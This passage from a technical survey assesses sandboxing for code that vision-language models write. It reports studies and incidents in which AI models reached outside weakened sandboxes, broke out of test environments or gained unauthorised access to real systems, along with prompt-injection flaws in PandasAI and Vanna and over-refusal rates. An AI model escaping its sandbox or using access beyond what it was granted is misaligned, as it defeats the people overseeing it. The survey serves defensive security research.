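ToolSmith falls between these cases. Its developers choose the practice questions, but its agent reads live web pages and search results that anyone could have written, so protecting only against accidents is not enough. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that outside services may return harmful content and say they tried to reduce this risk, but they do not explain how.

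### What the commercial providers document

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer hosted Python environments, so the code runs on the provider's computers instead of the developer's. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a tool that lets GPT-6 Astra crop, zoom and rotate images and read individual pixels. Google's *Code execution* describes similar image work by Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists images among the files Claude can process. The table gives the limits in these documents, except for OpenAI's network rule, which comes from its guide to a related tool.

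| Limit | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of environment | "Fully sandboxed virtual machine" | Not stated | Linux container, isolated from the host and other containers |
| Internet access | Off by default in hosted containers | Not stated | None |
| Running time | Not stated | 30 seconds | 90 seconds for each block of Python in one mode; a separate maximum for each call |
| Memory | 1 GB by default, up to 64 GB | Not stated | 5 GiB |
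| Installing libraries | Not stated | Not allowed | Not possible while the code runs |
| When the environment expires | After 20 minutes without use | Not stated | 30 days after creation |

Anthropic gives the most detail, including limits of 5 GiB of disk space and one processor, and file access only within a workspace folder. These are the company's own descriptions of its service, not security test results, but they are specific enough for an outside researcher to check, unlike a description that says only "secure".

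OpenAI's network rules vary by product. Code in a hosted container can connect to the internet only if an administrator has approved a list of sites for the organisation and the developer has turned on network access in the request. *Containers*, OpenAI's technical reference, lists only two network settings, one that blocks all connections and one that allows listed sites. But OpenAI's separate service for running agents allows outgoing connections by default, unless the developer has inherited a different policy from a template. Developers can block the network or restrict it to between 1 and 100 named hosts. A developer who moves a visual system from hosted containers to the agent service could give its code internet access without intending to.

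An offline container can still exchange information with the outside world through other tools. Claude's web search tool can pass its results into the container for filtering, so text from the internet can enter even though the code cannot connect to the internet. In some configurations, code in Anthropic's container can also call tools that the developer has supplied. The container's limits do not apply to those tools, so if one of them reads customer records, the developer has to restrict that access separately.

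By default, OpenAI's environment also uploads any files in the model's input to its container, which affects privacy. If a user attaches a shelf photo and a bank statement to the same request, the code can read both, although the question about mugs needs only the photo. Keeping unrelated files out of the request would avoid this.

### What strict isolation costs

Confinement most visibly limits the choice of software. Without internet access, a program cannot download a missing library or a trained object-detection model. The available image libraries also differ between systems. Google lists OpenCV and Pillow. Anthropic's list of commonly used libraries includes Pillow but not OpenCV, which Thyme loads automatically before running code. PyVision's solution to the nested-squares puzzle used a function from scikit-image, which appears on neither list. Without that library, the model would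 have to find another method or stop with an error.

Blocking the network also removes useful abilities. DeepEyesV2 would no longer be able to open full web pages from Python, and ToolSmith's generated tools would fail if the block included the local address they need. A developer can allow only the necessary destinations, but someone then has to maintain that list.

Strict time limits can make useful programs fail. A complicated operation on a very large photo might need more than the 10 seconds Thyme allows or the 30 Google allows. One remedy is to give the model the limit in advance, as S1-VL's instructions do. The newest version of Anthropic's tool also gives Claude the 90-second limit so that it can plan longer calculations. Google's environment lets the model rewrite code up to five times after an error, but each attempt makes the user wait longer.

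Starting a fresh environment and copying the photo into it also add some delay. Letting a model work in several steps adds separate overhead. Yang and colleagues found that using a sandbox required roughly ten times as many tokens, the small units of data that models process, as answering directly. That increase comes from the additional calls to the model, and much of it would remain if the code ran without isolation.

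A hosted container can be cheap. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month, then charges $0.05 an hour, with a minimum of five minutes. If every shelf question used the minimum, the free hours would cover 18,600 questions, and each further question would cost about 0.4 cents plus the usual charge for the model. At that price, the fee is unlikely to be the main reason to run generated code without a container.

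Destroying the environment after every turn would prevent an altered variable or file from affecting later code, but it would also delete the crops and variables that systems such as PyVision and Thyme reuse. As a compromise, S1-VL keeps the session for the whole task and then destroys it.

Hosted services leave some of this work to the developer. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer supplies the identifier of an earlier one. If a long answer pauses and the developer continues it without that identifier, the files created earlier in the answer are gone. OpenAI permanently discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use, so if a user returns later to ask about the same photo, the system may have to upload and crop it again.

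Anthropic warns that when Claude has both a hosted container and a tool that runs code on the developer's computer, it sometimes uses the wrong one or assumes that they share files. For example, it might save a crop in one and then fail to find it in the other. Anthropic recommends explaining in the model's instructions that the environments are separate, and passing results between them explicitly.

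## What tests and disclosed flaws show about sandboxes

Someone has to run code inside a sandbox to find out what it blocks, because the developer's description only states what it should block. Of the three main published tests, SandboxEval tests the environment without a model, CIRCLE tests a model together with its interpreter, and CyberSecEval 2 tests only the model, because it never runs the model's code. None of them involves images, but a sandbox puts the same limits on image-processing code as on any other code.

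### SandboxEval: what code can reach from inside

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 small Python programs that each check for something that harmful code might do on a Linux computer.

| Area | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reading information | 19 | Listing running programs, reading stored settings |
| Changing files | 17 | Deleting a file, changing who may open it |
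| Contacting the outside | 8 | Fetching a web page, sending an email |
| Other dangerous operations | 7 | Using up the processor, shutting the machine down |

The tests ran on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff gives each program its own container, an ordinary user account, a read-only copy of the data, and limits on time and resources. It blocks nearly all network traffic. It also uses gVisor, software that sits between a container and the host computer's kernel.

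Dyff blocked all eight forms of outside contact and all seven dangerous operations tested. On a research laptop without Dyff's protections, every test of outside contact succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. ViperGPT users who turn on automatic execution without setting up a sandbox run code in conditions close to the laptop's.

The tests also found that programs in Dyff could read the container's environment variables (settings the operating system passes to running software), which included keys and network addresses. Rabin and colleagues then reviewed whether the container needed these variables. Blocking the network does not fully protect such a key, because a program's output leaves the sandbox by design. If a malicious user got a visual system to print the key, it could appear in the answer.

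Some of the results are inferences. For file changes, the researchers checked whether the program had permission instead of making the change, and they substituted milder operations for the most dangerous ones. They tested how an environment is set up and did not search for unknown flaws in the container software. Set-up mistakes seem common, though. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

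Developers of visual systems could run the same 51 tests in their own sandboxes. The results would fill in much of what their papers leave out about files, accounts and network access.

### CIRCLE: requests that use up computing resources

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested seven models from OpenAI and Google that could write code and run it on the provider's computers. The models received 1,260 requests for tasks that use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty requests ask for this directly, and the other 1,200 pair each of 60 tasks with 20 innocent-sounding reasons, such as tuning a server. GPT-4.1 classified the outcomes.

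| Model | Refused | Suggested a safer task or asked a question | Code did not do the task | Ran successfully | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 15.8% | 37.9% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.9% | 10.8% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
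| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

Refusals were rare. o4-mini refused most often, but it also ran the requested code most often. Giving an innocent-sounding reason seems to have made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to run the code. The code ran successfully or timed out for 45.3% of requests with such a reason and 31.7% of direct requests, although there were only 60 direct requests.

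A task could count as "ran successfully" without breaking anything. Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, including 1 to 2 GB of memory, to avoid causing real harm. In one published example, the code created an array of just under 2 GB and the interpreter handled it. The figures therefore show how readily the models ran heavy code, not whether one customer's program slowed down another's. Many of the Gemini time-outs probably came from Google's 30-second limit, in which case the limit worked as intended.

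Refusing every heavy request would also be wrong for image tools, because ordinary image code can be heavy. A 50-megapixel photo takes up about 150 MB when each colour value occupies one byte. If a program converts the values to 64-bit numbers for a calculation, the photo takes up 1.2 GB, which is more than the default memory of OpenAI's containers. The user intends no attack, and the question gives no sign that the code will need so much memory. Fixed limits on memory and time handle both accidents like this and deliberate attempts to exhaust resources.

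### CyberSecEval 2: requests to attack the interpreter

An older test measured only whether models refused. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) sent models from the Llama, Code Llama and GPT families 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter. The requests were split equally among five categories: getting out of the container, gaining extra permissions, attacking other machines, keeping control after a break-in, and deceiving people. The models complied with 35% of the requests on average.

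A second model judged whether each response complied, but nobody ran the code. Some of it would probably have failed, and a good sandbox would have stopped more. The tested models date from early 2024 or before, so the 35% is not an estimate for current ones.

The test still illustrates a weakness of refusals, since an attacker can try again. If a model refused 65% of malicious requests and each attempt were independent, the chance of it refusing ten in a row would be 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request tends to refuse similar ones. But a blocked network connection stays blocked however often the attacker rewords the request.

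An agent's verbal refusals may also not match its actions. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) calls this the "language-execution security gap" and argues that earlier research had not measured it systematically.

### Newer tests of models in weak sandboxes

A separate concern is that newer models may escape a sandbox without an attacker's help. Deverett, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built a benchmark of containers with weaknesses such as wrong settings and kernel flaws. Claude Mythos Preview did so well on it that the benchmark can no longer measure progress. This does not show that the model could escape a container that lacks such weaknesses. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) adds that the benchmark covers only Docker-type containers, and that no equivalent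 test yet exists for gVisor or lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker.

Models sometimes leave a sandbox when doing so helps them finish a task. In O’Rahilly and Kaviani's *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026), Claude models received routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models had. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports less sandbox-breaking in that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

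O'Rahilly and Kaviani designed their scenarios to tempt models, so the rates do not predict how often a model would reach outside the sandbox while counting mugs. But a model in a visual system could still have a reason to do so. If `find` kept missing the kettle and the sandbox contained a key for a better detection service, using the key would help the model answer the question.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Their measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions before they run, and giving the model a way to report weaknesses. A developer of a visual system could adopt the first with almost no effort.

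The model's instructions must describe the sandbox accurately, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Those were cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, a very different setting from answering questions about images. But S1-VL's model is also told that it has no internet access, so a similar mistake could mislead it.

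### Flaws in libraries that run model-written code

The closest real cases to visual program synthesis come from data-analysis software. PandasAI, a Python library, answers questions about tables by having a model write code and then running it. ViperGPT does much the same with photos.

PandasAI had filters that restricted what the generated code could use. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the company's security testers got past these filters, partly because approved libraries gave access to other code that the filters did not cover. The CERT Coordination Center's official notice, *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), states that anyone with access to the chat could potentially run any Python code with the permissions of the PandasAI process. The flaw, CVE-2024-12366, affects versions 2.4.3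 and earlier.

Fixing it took a long time:

- In April 2023, an outside researcher reported the first problem publicly.
- In June 2024, NVIDIA reported further problems, and the maintainers released a first fix the next month.
- In November 2024, NVIDIA showed that ways around the fix remained.
- In February 2025, the official notice appeared, almost 22 months after the first report.

The maintainers added a choice of security settings, a checker that uses a language model to review the code, and an optional sandbox. NVIDIA considers the sandbox more dependable than the checker, which it thinks is open to further bypasses.

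A similar flaw affected Vanna, a library that turns questions into database queries and then charts the results using Python code written by a model. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* (2024) reports that a prompt injection could make Vanna run any Python code in place of the chart code, and that charting was on by default. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from JFrog, the security company that disclosed the flaw, reports that Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to setting up the library more safely, but the guide protects only users who follow it.

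Both cases are relevant to visual systems with similar designs. ToolSmith's allow-list and Thyme's scan also try to recognise dangerous code, and the programs they check may use large libraries that load other code. Vanna also resembles visual systems that work in a loop, because the output of one step became part of the prompt for the next. The main difference is that the attacker wrote to PandasAI and Vanna directly, while in PyVision the malicious text could also be in the photo. Neither case shows that ToolSmith's or Thyme's checks would fail, and nobody appears to have published an attack on them.

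### Files that outlived their conversation

A sandbox can also leak data without any malicious code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, uploaded a file called "secret.txt" to GPT-4's sandbox and then deleted the conversation. They could still read the file from a new conversation, even on another device.

The test shows that users could accidentally share files they thought they had deleted. Someone who has deleted a conversation containing a bank statement might later ask the system to combine all the files in the folder, then share the result. In a visual system, a request for a collage of "all my photos" could bring back a picture the user believed was gone. This danger is easier to overlook than strangers reading each other's files, which the test does not show because it used one person's account.

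The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI. The 20-minute expiry of OpenAI's current hosted containers would limit such leaks, but the researchers tested a different product.

### The image file as a separate risk

All the flaws so far involve what the generated program does, but an image file can cause harm even if the program is faultless. An image library has to decode the file before any code can work with the pixels, and most libraries do this in C or C++. In these languages, a decoder bug can let a malformed file overwrite memory it should not touch. The program may then crash or, in the worst case, run instructions from the file.

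In the shelf example, the model could write correct code that still causes damage when it opens the photo. Refusing harmful requests would not prevent this, because the request is innocent, and neither would reviewing the program, because it is supposed to open the photo.

Public advisories describe several such flaws in libraries that visual systems commonly use. These three affect only old versions:

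| Library | Flaw | What could trigger it | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| libwebp, which decodes WebP pictures | CVE-2023-4863 | Opening a malformed WebP file | 1.3.2 |
| OpenCV | CVE-2025-53644 | Opening a malformed JPEG file | 4.12.0 |
| Pillow | CVE-2025-48379 | Saving a large picture in the compressed DDS format | 11.3.0 |

The libwebp flaw was the most serious in practice, because attackers were already using it when Google fixed it in Chrome in September 2023. Pillow's ready-made packages also contained the flawed libwebp until version 10.0.1 updated it. The Pillow flaw in the table first appeared in version 11.2.0, so an installation with the libwebp fix could still have it.

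Pinning library versions, as VLM-in-Sandbox does, makes experiments repeatable but also preserves any flaws in those versions, potentially for years. A container without internet access cannot download patches, so someone has to rebuild it with current libraries.

A sandbox also protects against malicious image files only if they are decoded inside it. Many systems open the photo earlier, for instance to shrink it for the model or to make a preview. If a web server does this with its normal permissions, a malformed file could compromise the server before the generated program exists. PyVision loads the photo into a variable before the generated code uses it, so the risk depends on where that loading happens. Decoding the file in a restricted process and passing on only the pixels would reduce this risk and remove embedded data such as the location.

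An image file can fill the memory without exploiting a bug, because image formats compress well and a small file can expand to an enormous picture. By default, Pillow issues a warning above about 89 million pixels and an error above twice that number. The error would also stop a legitimate photo from a 200-megapixel phone camera, so a developer who wants to accept such photos has to raise the limit and provide more memory.

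The nearest published case in a model's own sandbox involved a spreadsheet. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Park describes uploading an Excel file with a link in it to ChatGPT in June 2024. The sandbox failed to process the file, other parts of the service handled the failure badly, and the user saw only a general error message. OpenAI had fixed the problem by December 2024. Park argues that attackers could use such weaknesses to crash services or steal data, but the published test shows only the error. The case is relevant to images because uploaded files pass through several programs, any of which can fail on an unexpected file.

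### Isolation as the main protection

NVIDIA argues that isolation is the only reliable boundary for model-written code and that filters are a secondary measure. PandasAI's filters needed repeated repairs, which supports this view. Isolation also helps against malformed images, which filters on generated code cannot detect. If an attacker uses such an image to take over the program that opens it, the container can still limit the damage.

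Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Rabin and colleagues found exposed keys in an otherwise well-protected environment. These failures are reasons to test and update a sandbox and to keep valuable data away from it, more than reasons to rely on something else.

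A more basic limit is that isolation protects only what is outside the sandbox, and the user's photo is inside it. Park showed that code in ChatGPT's sandbox could keep running in the background and change documents uploaded later in the same session. The environment was reset at the end of the session, but a session could last for hours. A similar program in a visual system could alter every photo uploaded later in the session without escaping the sandbox.

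### What refusals and code review add

Bhatt and colleagues agree that a hardened sandbox comes first, but they also want developers to train models to refuse malicious requests. They point out that some attacks don't require escaping the sandbox, such as using the interpreter's normal functions to attack other machines or send deceptive messages. This argument is strongest when the code can use the network, because a sandbox that blocks outside connections stops most of these attacks whether or not the model refuses.

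Refusing too many requests also makes a model less useful. In a separate part of CyberSecEval 2, Bhatt and colleagues gave models harmless computer security requests that sounded suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but one version of Code Llama refused 70%. An image tool with a similar tendency might refuse to delete temporary crops or to read a photographed password reminder to its owner.

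Code review is useful against mistakes. For example, it could catch a program that saves a crop over the original photo, which a sandbox would allow because the program has permission to write there. Review seems weaker against attackers, judging by the language-model checker in PandasAI and the developers who missed the poisoned VisProg programs.

The evidence therefore favours isolation as the main protection for everything outside the sandbox, with other measures for what has to be inside it. For a system that answers questions about photos, the most useful additions are to give the code a copy of the photo instead of the original, keep unrelated files and keys out of the sandbox, start a new environment for each user and stop all processes when the task ends.

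How much each layer contributes is still a matter of judgement, because none of the studies described here measured it. Doing so would require running the same attacks and ordinary questions on one visual system while switching the refusals, code checks and isolation on and off separately.
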